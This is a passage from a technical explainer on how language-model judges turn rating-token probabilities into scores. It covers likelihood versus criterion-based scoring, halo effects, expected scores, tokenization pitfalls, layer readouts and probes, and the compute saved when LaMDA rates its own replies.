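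Suppose someone writes "I spent June in Lisbon", the criterion is interestingness, and one in ten replies to this message is interesting. The figures in this table are invented.

| Reply | Probability of the reply | Probability of "interesting", given the reply | Probability of the reply, given "interesting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That must have been lovely." | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| "June smells of sardines there." | 0.0000001 | 0.80 | 0.0000008 |

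The remark about sardines has a rating 16 times as high. But the polite reply is 20,000 times as common, so its likelihood is 1,250 times as high. Both replies have five words, so averaging over tokens would make little difference. Naming the criterion halved the probability of the polite reply and multiplied that of the other by eight. A program could recover the ranking by dividing the last column by the first column of figures, which gives 0.5 and 8, but GPTScore does not do this.

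The equation assumes a single consistent set of probabilities, which a language model doesn't guarantee. The probability it gives to a reply after "write something interesting" may not match what Bayes' rule would predict from the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" when asked "is this interesting?" The correction therefore might not rank replies the same way as a rating token. Likelihood scores are also less misleading for some criteria than for others. For fluency, the extra term often shifts the score in the right direction, because fluent sentences are usually more common than ungrammatical ones.

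Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, describe an earlier method, FED, that looks like a likelihood score but belongs on the other side of the equation. FED measures how likely DialoGPT, the conversational model mentioned above, is to continue with a particular remark *after* the reply. If "Wow! Very interesting." is a likely next remark and "That's really boring" is not, the reply scores well on interestingness. For positive remarks $p_i$ and negative remarks $n_i$, the score of a reply $r$ to a conversation $c$ is

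$$\sum_i \log P(p_i\mid c,r)-\sum_i \log P(n_i\mid c,r)$$

These remarks serve as verdicts several words long. FED compares the same remarks after every reply, so a reply doesn't score higher just because it is common. But if people don't write such remarks, the model will have learned little about when they occur.

The results reflect that condition. Mehri and Eskenazi wrote the remarks by hand, adjusted them slightly using 10 conversations, and compared the resulting scores with human ratings of replies by people and two chatbots, Meena and the older Mitsuku. These are the Spearman correlations for the DialoGPT version they had used when adjusting the remarks.

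| Quality | FED score against human ratings | One person's rating against the others' average |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Specific | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Relevant | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Correct (no misunderstanding of the conversation) | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Understandable | 0.11 | 0.52 |

For the other three versions of DialoGPT, the figures for "relevant" and "correct" were close to zero. Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the differences to the training data, which came from Reddit. Replies there vary a lot in how interesting they are, and people comment on it. Most replies are understandable, and people rarely say that a reply is relevant.

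This is a problem for LaMDA's most heavily weighted criterion, sensibleness, which is much closer to "correct" and "relevant" than to "interesting". A 2020 model that was not trained to rate replies could detect to some extent whether a reply was interesting, but could barely detect whether it made sense. *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (2022) proposed a simpler variant, which adds up the log-likelihoods of one fixed set of follow-up remarks.

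### The named criterion or a general impression

A model could do well on many of these tests without distinguishing between criteria. Toxic, threatening and profane sentences overlap, so a single score for nastiness would correlate with all of them. If the sensibleness, specificity and interestingness ratings in a system like LaMDA's all measured the same general impression $g$, the ranking formula would reduce to $3g+g+g=5g$, and one rating would produce the same order as three.

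Psychologists call it the halo effect when a person's overall impression of something influences their ratings of its particular qualities. Early work on language models showed signs of something similar. Fu and colleagues found that GPTScore often improved when they added the definition of a second, closely correlated criterion to the first. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) edited texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular quality, and concluded that language models confuse criteria.

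Correlated ratings don't prove a halo effect, because good qualities really do occur together. A student who argues well probably also writes decent sentences. In Sunkavalli's data, 12 judges rated 977 Brazilian exam essays on five writing skills. The judges' ratings on different skills had average correlations of 0.48 to 0.79, but the human scores also correlated with each other, at 0.64.

To separate the two explanations, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the essay, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the skill. He then correlated the model's errors across skills. If the essays that a judge rates higher than predicted for grammar also tend to get higher ratings than predicted for argument, that suggests a halo effect. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

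It is uncertain whether language-model judges show more halo than human raters. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they might, but the people and the judges had rated different essays on different scales. When he had the judges rate English essays on the same traits as two trained people, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. The measure of halo is also unstable. The same human raters scored between 0 and 0.26 when he analysed them alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when he analysed them with the judges.

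Asking about one skill at a time reduced the effect. In a follow-up with six cheaper judges, requesting each skill's rating separately instead of all five together lowered the median correlation of the errors from 0.31 to 0.16. The correlation fell for five of the six judges. Sunkavalli added this test after seeing the main results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it fits with other recent work. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria it rates alongside it, even when the response is the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements as its main method for the same reason.

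LaMDA's format already follows this advice, because each rating example contains one criterion and one rating. A program that reads token scores should also return to the end of the response before adding the next criterion. If it leaves "SENSIBLE 1" in the text and then adds "INTERESTING", the model will condition the second rating on the first.

Separate prompts don't guarantee that the model's rating depends on the criterion. A more direct test is to reverse the criterion and change nothing else. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 medical conversations in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. If a response passes on "recommends seeing a doctor", it should fail on "does not recommend seeing a doctor". A judge that chose pass or fail by coin toss would change its verdict about half the time. The judge they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8 percent of cases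 for responses written by Google's Gemma and 32.2 percent for those written by Meta's Llama.

Some of this reflects a weak judge, since Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024. It also missed changes to the response. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and compared a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired responses, and the researchers' manual checks may not have caught every failure. The reversed criterion also has to be the exact negation of the original. If "warm" becomes "cold", a neutral reply should fail both, so the verdict should not change.

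The same paper reports that a classifier could predict the judge's verdicts better than chance from the criterion's text alone, without seeing a response. This is weaker evidence, because some criteria are hard to meet. If a criterion requires both a named drug and the correct starting dose, predicting "fail" would often match even a perfect judge's verdict. Bagaria and colleagues ran the reversal tests because they recognised this alternative explanation.

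The study counted only changes of verdict, so it could miss large responses to the wording. If reversing the criterion lowered the yes-probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the verdict would still be "yes". Developers who read token scores can run a more sensitive version of the test by asking whether a reply contains medical advice and, separately, whether it is free of medical advice. The two yes-probabilities should add up to about 1. If they are 0.9 and 0.7, the model is leaning towards "yes" whatever the question.

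### How a rating forms inside the network

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, looked for the computation that produces a rating in two judges, Themis and Prometheus, which are language models further trained to rate text. They also examined Llama-3-8B, the model Themis is based on, which makes it possible to see how much of that computation exists before the further training.

They had GPT-4o insert a single error into each of a set of news article summaries. Four types of error affected readability, such as a misspelling or a wrong tense, and four affected accuracy, such as a swapped name or a changed number. They ran the judge on the summary with the error while replacing the values at one place in the network with those from the original summary. If the error lowers the rating from 4 to 2 and the replacement brings it back to 3, that place accounts for half of the error's effect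 on the rating.

Each of these networks has 32 layers that process the text in sequence. The first few layers registered the error at the changed word. Around layers 13 to 15 in Themis, attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text) carried the result to the last position, from which the model predicts the rating token. Later layers turned it into a rating. When Vasava and Jiang converted the intermediate values at each layer into token probabilities, the probability of the five possible ratings stayed near zero until about layer 22 and rose sharply around layer 26. In Prometheus, the rise came one layer earlier.

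The most relevant result on separate criteria comes from Vasava and Jiang, who switched off attention heads, the units that make up the attention in each layer, one at a time. In the judge model Themis, heads in layers 10 and 11 affected the rating for all eight types of error, which suggests a shared mechanism for detecting that something is wrong. But readability errors also involved heads in layers 7 to 9, where accuracy errors had much less effect. The judge seems to process different types of error partly with the same heads and partly with different ones.

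This does not show that the criterion's name controls the rating. Vasava and Jiang varied the error in the summary but kept one fixed prompt for each judge, so they did not test whether changing the criterion changes the rating of the same summary. They also kept only the pairs in which the error had changed the rating. Their description of an orderly process therefore covers only the errors that the judges caught.

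In Llama-3-8B, which was not trained as a judge, information about the error took much the same route to the last position as in Themis, and the rating emerged at layer 28. But the rating changed in only about 39 percent of the pairs, far less often than in Themis. This fits earlier results showing that a model not trained to rate can already do much of the necessary computation, but that the difference between the responses often does not affect its rating.

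The choice of prompt and rating tokens can affect that last step. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies a small set of components in the middle and later layers that compute a judgement, and concludes that reliability also depends on how their result reaches the output token. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) ranked 50 judges on eight benchmarks, once by their written verdicts and once by a reading of their internal values. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.55, and their top judges differed on seven of the eight benchmarks. A model can therefore write a poor verdict even when its internal values contain a better one.

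## Turning token probabilities into one number

The rating a judge writes is only one of several numbers that a program can take from the probabilities of the rating tokens. Suppose a judge rates two replies from 1 to 5 and gives these probabilities:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Reply B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

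With greedy decoding, the judge would output "5" for both replies, but it assigns the top two ratings a combined probability of 80 percent for reply B and 65 percent for reply A. Whether this difference affects the score depends on the formula.

### Five formulas

Let $p_k$ be the probability of rating $k$, scaled so that the ratings together have a probability of 1. The *most probable rating*, or mode, is the $k$ with the largest $p_k$, which is 5 for both replies. The *expected score*, or mean, weights each rating by its probability:

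$$\mu=\sum_k k\,p_k$$

For reply A this gives $1(0.02)+2(0.08)+3(0.25)+4(0.25)+5(0.40)=3.93$, and the same sum for reply B gives 4.07. The formula treats the ratings as evenly spaced, so a step from 1 to 2 counts as much as a step from 4 to 5.

The expected score became popular through *G-Eval* (2023), in which Liu, Iter and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate generated text. *G-Eval* noted the benefits of the expected score but, according to Wang and colleagues, did not compare it with the most probable rating.

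Wang and colleagues also tried a *risk-averse mean*, which lowers the score of a response that might be bad. It subtracts the lower semi-deviation, a measure of spread that counts only the ratings below the mean:

$$\mu-\sigma_-,\qquad \sigma_-=\sqrt{\sum_{k<\mu}p_k(\mu-k)^2}$$

Reply A drops to 3.10 and reply B to 3.17. B's lead shrinks because B has more probability on a rating of 1. The order can also change. A reply certain to get a 4 still scores 4, while one with an 80 percent chance of a 5 and a 20 percent chance of a 1 falls from 4.2 to about 2.8.

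The other two formulas are for questions with a yes-or-no answer. The *yes-probability* $y$, which self-diagnosis used, is the same as the expected score if "Yes" counts as 1 and "No" as 0. The *log-odds* are

$$\log\frac{y}{1-y}=z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}}$$

where $z$ is a token's logit. Log-odds put responses in the same order as yes-probabilities but spread out the values near 0 and 1. Yes-probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost identical, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9.

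### Which tokens to count

The scaling step is called renormalising. Without it, an expected score also depends on how often the model would write something other than a rating. If a fifth of the probability falls on other tokens, a reply that should score 4.0 gets 3.2.

A rating can also have several spellings. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a leading space are usually different tokens, and a program should add up their probabilities before dividing by the total for all the ratings. Suppose the model gives 0.40 to "Yes", 0.20 to "yes" with a leading space, 0.35 to "No" and 0.01 to "no" with a leading space. Counting only the capitalised forms gives a yes-probability of 0.53, while counting all four gives 0.63. The program has to add probabilities rather than logits, since adding logits would multiply their exponentials. It should also check what tends to follow, because "No" can begin "No problems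 found".

If the model writes other text around its rating, the program first has to find the right position. When the prompt had asked for a fixed phrase such as "Rating A:", Wang and colleagues looked for that phrase. Otherwise, they took the last position at which the rating tokens had a combined probability above 0.5. If there was no such position, they recorded the lowest rating, so a formatting failure counted as a bad response. When they asked the smaller models for a rating without an explanation, they avoided the search by writing the opening words of the answer themselves and reading the next token.

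Numbers of two or more digits cause a more serious problem. Some models store "10" as a single token, while others split it into "1" and "0". In a model that splits it, the probability of "1" at the first position covers both the worst rating and the best one. The program then needs a second step:

$$P(\text{10})=P(\text{“1”})\times P(\text{“0”}\mid\text{“1”})$$

Suppose a reply has a 60 percent chance of a 10, 30 percent of a 9 and 10 percent of an 8. Its expected score is 9.5. A program that reads only the first token and counts "1" as a rating of 1 would compute 4.1 and rank the reply below a mediocre one scoring 6.5.

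This may have happened in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), which asked judge models for a rating from 0 to 10 and computed expected scores from the next-token probabilities. On ten sets of response pairs, the expected scores from Phi-4, Llama 3.3 70B and Selene-1 (a model trained as a judge) were higher for the right response 80 to 82 percent of the time. For the three Qwen models, the figure was 57 to 71 percent, compared with 74 to 76 percent for the ratings they wrote out and 78 to 80 percent for their yes-probabilities.

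Girrbach and colleagues attribute the poor results to badly calibrated probabilities. But Qwen's tokenizers split numbers into single digits, so a rating of 10 starts with the same token as a rating of 1. This is at least as plausible a cause, and it would affect good responses most. A scale from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 9 avoids the problem.

### Why the average usually wins

Wang and colleagues compared the expected score with the most probable rating in 120 cases, and the expected score was more accurate in 92 of them. The cases combined four judges, three ways of asking for a judgement, prompts with and without a chain of thought, and five sets of response pairs. Four of those sets make up RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response. These are the RewardBench accuracies when the judge rated one response at a time from 1 to 9, without a chain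 of thought:

| Judge | Most probable rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% |

Ties account for nearly all of the gain in the two judges for which Wang and colleagues counted them. GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied on 17 percent of pairs. The expected score was right on 72 percent of those pairs, which is 22 points better than guessing, so it should improve overall accuracy by about $0.17\times 22=3.7$ percentage points. The actual gain was 4.0. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable ratings tied on 35 percent of pairs, and the expected score was right on 69 percent of those, so the gain should be about 6.7 points. The actual gain was 7.1.

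A finer scale did little to reduce ties between most probable ratings. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's ties rose to 20 percent and Llama's fell only to 24 percent, presumably because the judges kept choosing the same few numbers. Rounding the expected score to a whole number worked much better on that scale, with ties on 3 and 7 percent of pairs. On a short scale, rounding often brings the ties back, as with replies A and B above, which both round to 4.

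Using a risk-averse mean made little difference to accuracy. On RewardBench, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0 to 88.4 percent and Llama's from 79.3 to 79.9 percent. On MT-Bench, a smaller set with several human judgements for each pair, one judge's accuracy rose by 0.2 points and the other's fell by 0.1.

Probabilities are also useful when a judge compares two responses directly. Judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so researchers usually ask twice, swapping the order. Suppose the judge gives response A a 90 percent chance of being better when A comes first and a 30 percent chance when A comes second. Its written verdicts would be one for A and one for B, which is a tie, but the average probability for A is 60 percent, so A wins. With Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, averaging the probabilities before picking a verdict raised accuracy from 56.7 to 73.1 percent.

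The expected score doesn't always correlate better with human scores than the most probable rating does. In *Beyond the Surface*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured both correlations for several models on three benchmarks. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average correlation was slightly lower with expected scores than with the most probable ratings. A developer who has some human ratings can easily compare the two methods, since both use the same model output.

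### Reasoning before the rating

Judges often write a chain of thought before they rate a response. Wang and colleagues found that this made the rating probabilities much more concentrated. For single responses on RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.82 points on the nine-point scale without a chain of thought and 0.31 points with one.

A rating that follows a chain of thought depends on what that particular chain says. If $x$ is the response and $c$ is a possible chain of thought, the overall probability of a rating $s$ is

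$$P(s\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(s\mid x,c)$$

but a program that generates a single chain reads only $P(s\mid x,c)$. Say a model is equally likely to start by pointing out a factual error, which leads to a 3, or by praising a clear structure, which leads to an 8. Averaged over both openings, the expected score is 5.5. Once the model has written about the error, nearly all of the probability is on 3. The earlier uncertainty is gone, even though the model has learned nothing new about the response.

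Wang and colleagues found that when judges gave ratings, the expected score was more accurate without a chain of thought in 30 of 40 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B rating single responses on RewardBench, leaving out the chain of thought raised the accuracy of the expected score from 72.7 to 79.3 percent, but that of the most probable rating only from 69.6 to 72.2 percent. GPT-4o's most probable rating was slightly more accurate with the chain of thought, at 85.1 percent against 84.0 percent.

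Small judges needed the reasoning to pick the better of two responses. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4 to 33.4 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that weak models find direct comparison harder, so the reasoning helps them more than its effect on the probabilities hurts.

The benefit of a chain of thought also depends on how much the prompt explains. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o rate responses from 1 to 5 and averaged five sampled ratings for each. When the prompt included evaluation criteria and a reference answer, the correlation with human scores was 0.666 with a chain of thought and 0.664 without. When the prompt had neither, the correlations were 0.487 and 0.422. Reasoning may therefore be more useful when a rating prompt gives only the name of a criterion, at least for a model with no training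 on that criterion.

Lai and colleagues also found mixed results. Reasoning improved the most probable ratings overall, but it improved expected scores for only half of their models and worsened them for the other half. The judges in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and Wang and colleagues asked theirs for only a short explanation, so the results may not hold for newer models that reason at length.

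### Sampling instead of reading probabilities

A program can also sample the rating from the distribution, but the result is unstable. Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten ratings for each response from twelve judges, using 5,000 prompts and a temperature of 0.7. Even the most consistent judges matched their own most frequent rating only 70 to 80 percent of the time, and the least consistent did so 40 to 50 percent of the time.

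In the example at the start of this section, one random draw for each reply would put B above A 40 percent of the time, A above B 31 percent, and the two level 29 percent.

Yamauchi and colleagues found that the mean of five sampled ratings correlated better with human scores than greedy decoding or the samples' majority or median. This held in all twelve comparisons, which covered GPT-4o with and without a chain of thought and Llama-3.1-70B with one, each with four versions of the prompt. With the full prompt, averaging raised the correlation from 0.593 to 0.641 for Llama and from 0.635 to 0.666 for GPT-4o with a chain of thought. The researchers explain that a mean can express a judge's uncertainty between 4 and 5 as 4.5, whereas the majority and the median give one or the other.

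If the judge writes no reasoning and samples at a temperature of 1, the average of its sampled ratings slowly approaches the expected score. The typical error of an average of $n$ samples is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. Replies A and B both have a standard deviation of about 1.1, and their expected scores differ by 0.14. Reducing the typical error of the estimated difference to 0.14 would take about 118 ratings of each reply. Reading the probabilities gives both expected scores with no sampling error.

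When the model writes a chain of thought before scoring, however, sampling repeatedly has an advantage over reading the probabilities once. Each sample can follow a different line of reasoning, so the average includes some of the uncertainty that a single chain leaves out.

Coarse ratings can also hide a pattern that researchers are looking for. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked twelve models to rate general statements such as "Ducks lay eggs". People accept a statement about a rare property if the property is distinctive, as in "Mosquitoes carry malaria", so how much commonness affects acceptance depends on how distinctive the property is. Individual models' whole-number ratings showed this dependence only weakly, but averaging the ratings of commonness and distinctiveness across models made it clearer. Expected ratings, which the researchers also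 compared with the written ones, can give finer values from a single model.

### A graded scale or a yes-or-no question

Judges tend to use only the top of a graded scale. In the tests by Girrbach and colleagues, two of the large judges gave even the *rejected* responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.3 70B gave the preferred response a higher rating in 50.1 percent of pairs and at least an equal rating in 92.6 percent, so 42.5 percent of the pairs were ties. The ten-point scale reduced ties to 27.1 percent. (The ten-point prompt, as printed, still tells the judge to write a number between 1 and 5 above a rubric that goes up to 10, which can't have helped.)

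Expected scores can still be too high, but they preserve small differences between high ratings. Girrbach and colleagues compared them with written ratings and with the probability of "yes" when the judge is asked whether a response is good. They used ten sets of response pairs and seven sets of graded ratings from 1 to 5, some by people and some by GPT-4. The figures below are average accuracies for the pairs, with ties between written ratings broken at random, and average Pearson correlations for the graded ratings.

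| Judge | Pairs: written | Pairs: expected | Pairs: yes-probability | Graded: written | Graded: expected | Graded: yes-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Selene-1 | 78% | 82% | 74% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to either method, because the judges wrote feedback before their written ratings but answered immediately for the token scores, and the prompts described quality differently. Some of the differences in results may therefore come from the feedback and the prompts rather than from how the program read the score.

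Yes-probabilities worked reasonably well on pairs because only the order of the two scores matters. A judge that gives the better response 0.999 and the other 0.998 is right. Pearson correlation also depends on the spacing between scores, and most of the yes-probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Suppose people rate five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge's yes-probabilities are 0.10, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995. The judge ranks the responses in the same order as people do, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.74. Converting the yes-probabilities to log-odds raises it to 0.88.

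Yes-probabilities have another weakness besides spacing. In another test, Girrbach and colleagues had judges score responses from 22 models to 1,000 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with those of GPT-5-Mini using Spearman correlation. This measure ignores spacing, so log-odds would have given the same results as yes-probabilities. Expected scores still did better for Phi-4 (0.42 against 0.39), Llama (0.45 against 0.31) and Selene-1 (0.48 against 0.35). This may be because a yes-probability estimates whether a response is good enough to count as "good", and two responses can both clearly qualify even if one is much better. The reference ranking came from another model, though, so the test doesn't show which score is closer to human judgement.

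A yes-or-no question is the obvious choice for criteria with a natural dividing line, such as whether a reply contains medical advice. For criteria that come in degrees, such as interestingness, the results favour an expected score on a short scale.

### The numbers on the scale

A judge's scores should correlate equally well with human ratings on scales of 1 to 5 and 2 to 6, because both scales have the same number of steps. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) tested this on news summaries that people had rated for coherence. The Spearman correlations below are for ratings that the judges wrote with greedy decoding.

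| Scale | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.384 | 0.452 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.309 | 0.468 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.257 | 0.313 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.336 |

The judges favoured particular numbers regardless of the summary. On the scale from 2 to 6, Llama models mostly answered 4, while smaller Qwen models leaned towards 2. An expected score would have the same bias because it is calculated from the same probabilities.

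Fujinuma's correction uses a smaller model from the same family, which favours the same numbers but is worse at judging. It replaces the log-probability of each rating with

$$\log p_{\text{main}}-\lambda\log p_{\text{small}}$$

and picks the rating with the highest result. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. In an invented case, the main model gives 0.45 to a rating of 4 and 0.40 to a rating of 5, while the small model gives them 0.60 and 0.15. With $\lambda=0.5$, the correction amounts to dividing each of the main model's probabilities by the square root of the small model's. The results are 0.58 for the 4 and 1.03 for the 5, so the rating changes to 5.

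The correction raised the average Spearman correlation across the four scales from 0.392 to 0.438 for Qwen2.5-14B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 0.344 to 0.375 with a 1-billion-parameter assistant, but only to 0.349 with a 3-billion-parameter one. Most of the benefit came on the scale from 2 to 6, and both assistants slightly lowered Llama's correlation on the scales from 0 to 4 and 3 to 7. An assistant that is too capable can cancel good judgement as well as bias. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model assisted the 14-billion-parameter one, the correlation on the scale from 1 to 5 dropped to 0.282.

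This method loses much of the simplicity of using one model because it needs a second set of weights. Fujinuma also used human ratings of a tenth of the articles to choose the settings. Trying several scales on a small labelled sample may work as well without a second model.

It also helps to describe the ends of the scale. Yamauchi and colleagues varied how many of the five ratings the prompt described. The correlation with human scores was highest when the prompt described only 1 and 5, and also describing the ratings in between made little difference.

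### Reading the layers before the output

The final probabilities can leave out information that earlier layers contain. Lai and colleagues computed a rating from the hidden state at each layer and found that ratings from one or more intermediate layers matched human judgments better than those from the last layer. In two models they examined closely, the best layers were roughly the 20th to the 30th. They suggest that the last layer specialises in predicting the next token and loses some finer detail about quality.

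Their method, LAGER, combines all the layers. Let $h^{(l)}$ be the hidden state at layer $l$ and $U_s$ the row of output weights that belongs to rating $s$. The combined logit is

$$z_s=\sum_{l=0}^{L} w_l\,\langle U_s,h^{(l)}\rangle$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $l=0$ refers to the input before the first layer, and $w_l$ is the weight of each layer. A softmax over the ratings then gives probabilities, and the program computes the expected score as usual.

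Developers can make the weights equal or tune them on a small set of responses with human scores. Lai and colleagues tuned them once per model and used the same weights on all three benchmarks. The table shows the average Spearman correlations with human scores. Half of the results come from prompting the model to reason first.

| Model | Most probable rating | Expected score | LAGER, equal weights | LAGER, tuned weights |
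|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |

Without tuning, using every layer was worse than the ordinary expected score for InternLM and only slightly better for the other two. The larger gains required human scores, and for Mistral even tuning added just 0.01 to the expected score. (Likelihood scores did very badly on the same benchmarks, with average correlations between −0.135 and −0.046 for these models.)

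A linear probe departs further from the model's own rating. Girrbach and colleagues gave a judge the rating prompt, took the hidden state $h$ at the position where the rating would appear, and trained a new set of weights $v$ to separate good responses from bad ones:

$$\hat y=\sigma\big(\langle v,h\rangle+b\big)$$

Here $b$ is a constant. The yes-probability has the same form, as the formula in the first section shows, but its weights are the output weights for "Yes" minus those for "No". The probe instead uses weights fitted to labelled examples, so it can work even if the model doesn't answer in the required format. The judge Prometheus never followed the prompts for token scores, but a probe on its hidden state reached 73 percent accuracy on pairs, compared with 66 percent for its written ratings. Phi-4 did follow the prompts, and its probes were no better on pairs than the expected score,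 with both at 79 to 80 percent. On graded ratings, the probes were clearly worse, with a correlation of about 0.47, compared with 0.59 for the expected score.

A linear probe is a small separate classifier with several thousand weights. It has the same structure as a standard reward model with a linear head, except that the network beneath it is frozen. Its training labels determine what it looks for, and calling it a reading of the model's internal opinion obscures that. LAGER with equal weights adds no trained parameters. Tuned LAGER falls in between, because it still uses the model's own output weights for each rating but fits one number per layer to human scores, or 33 numbers for a model with 32 layers.

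A probe can be trained without human labels. In the experiments, one set of labels came from preference pairs that GPT-4 had annotated. In another, every response from a strong model was labelled good and every response from a weaker model was labelled bad. Probes trained on the two sets had almost the same accuracy on pairs, though results varied considerably between training runs. Labelling by source takes little effort, but a probe could partly learn to recognise the strong model's style instead of quality.

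### When the interface hides the probabilities

Developers who run a model themselves can use any of these methods. Companies that offer a model over the internet may return only some of the probabilities or none, which limits the methods their users can choose from.

| What the program can see | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| Hidden states and output weights | All of the scores above, including LAGER and probes |
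| Probabilities of all tokens | All five formulas |
| Probabilities of the top 20 tokens | The most probable rating, and usually a good estimate of the others on a short scale |
| Only the written text | The written rating, or the average of several samples |

A list of the top 20 tokens is usually enough for a scale from 1 to 5, because a missing rating can't be more probable than the last token on the list. Suppose the list gives 0.55 to "5", 0.30 to "4" and 0.12 to "3", and its last token has a probability of 0.0001. The ratings 1 and 2 are missing, so each has a probability of at most 0.0001. The expected score is 4.443 to three decimal places, whether both probabilities are zero or both are at that maximum.

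The same list is less suitable for a scale from 1 to 99, because it can include at most 20 of the ratings. Log-odds also can't be calculated exactly when one of the two answers is missing from the list. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.97 and "No" is missing, we can tell only that the log-odds are at least 9.2, and we can't rank two responses if we have only a lower bound like this for each.

If the interface returns only text, the program has to sample repeatedly or accept a single coarse rating. Providers can change limits such as OpenAI's 20-token maximum, and the limits can differ between models. Before choosing a scale or formula, developers should check the current documentation for the exact model, including whether the interface returns probabilities when the model reasons first.

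## What computation is saved, and when

Because LaMDA has already processed the conversation and its own reply, Thoppilan and colleagues argue, rating the reply takes only a few more tokens. How much this saves depends on five conditions:

- The model that rates the reply also wrote it.
- The rating prompt comes after the reply, and the text before it stays the same.
- The intermediate results from writing the reply are still in memory.
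- The model gives its rating without writing a chain of thought first.
- The alternative is a separate classifier of similar size.

The LaMDA paper doesn't mention the last condition, but it matters a great deal because a small classifier can need less computation even when the other four hold.

### The key-value cache

In each layer, the network computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Attention compares the query $q_t$ of the current token with the keys $k_j$ of all the tokens so far, and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values $v_j$. In its standard form, with keys of length $d$, this is

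$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t}a_{tj}\,v_j,\qquad a_{tj}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{i\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}$$

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so text added later can't change them. The program can store them in what is called the key-value cache. For each new token, the model then computes only that token's vectors and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.

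With the cache, rating one reply on several criteria also takes little computation, because each rating prompt can continue from the same cached text.

*SGLang* (2023) describes a system for running language models that supports this kind of branching. Earlier systems mostly discarded the cache at the end of a request, but SGLang keeps it in a tree, where requests that start with the same text share a branch. One example program processes an essay once, then splits into three copies to assess its clarity, originality and evidence. When memory runs out, SGLang deletes the least recently used branch ends first, so text that several requests share stays cached longer.

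Rating each criterion separately, which reduced halo effects in Sunkavalli's tests, may therefore cost less than the number of requests suggests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that separate ratings multiplied the number of requests by the number of criteria but raised the cost by a much smaller factor.

### A worked comparison

A common estimate is that a model needs 2 floating-point operations (FLOP), one multiplication and one addition, per parameter for each token it processes. LaMDA has 137 billion parameters, so it needs about $2.7\times10^{11}$ FLOP per token.

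Suppose the conversation so far is 200 tokens long, and LaMDA generates 16 candidate replies of 50 tokens each. It rates each candidate on four criteria, and each rating takes two extra tokens, for a total of $16\times4\times2=128$ tokens. A separate classifier would have to process the conversation and all the candidates, a total of $200+16\times50=1{,}000$ tokens.

| | Self-rating | 137B classifier | 1B classifier |
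|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 128 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| FLOP | $3.5\times10^{13}$ | $2.7\times10^{14}$ | $2\times10^{12}$ |
| Memory for extra weights, at 2 bytes each | None | 274 GB | 2 GB |

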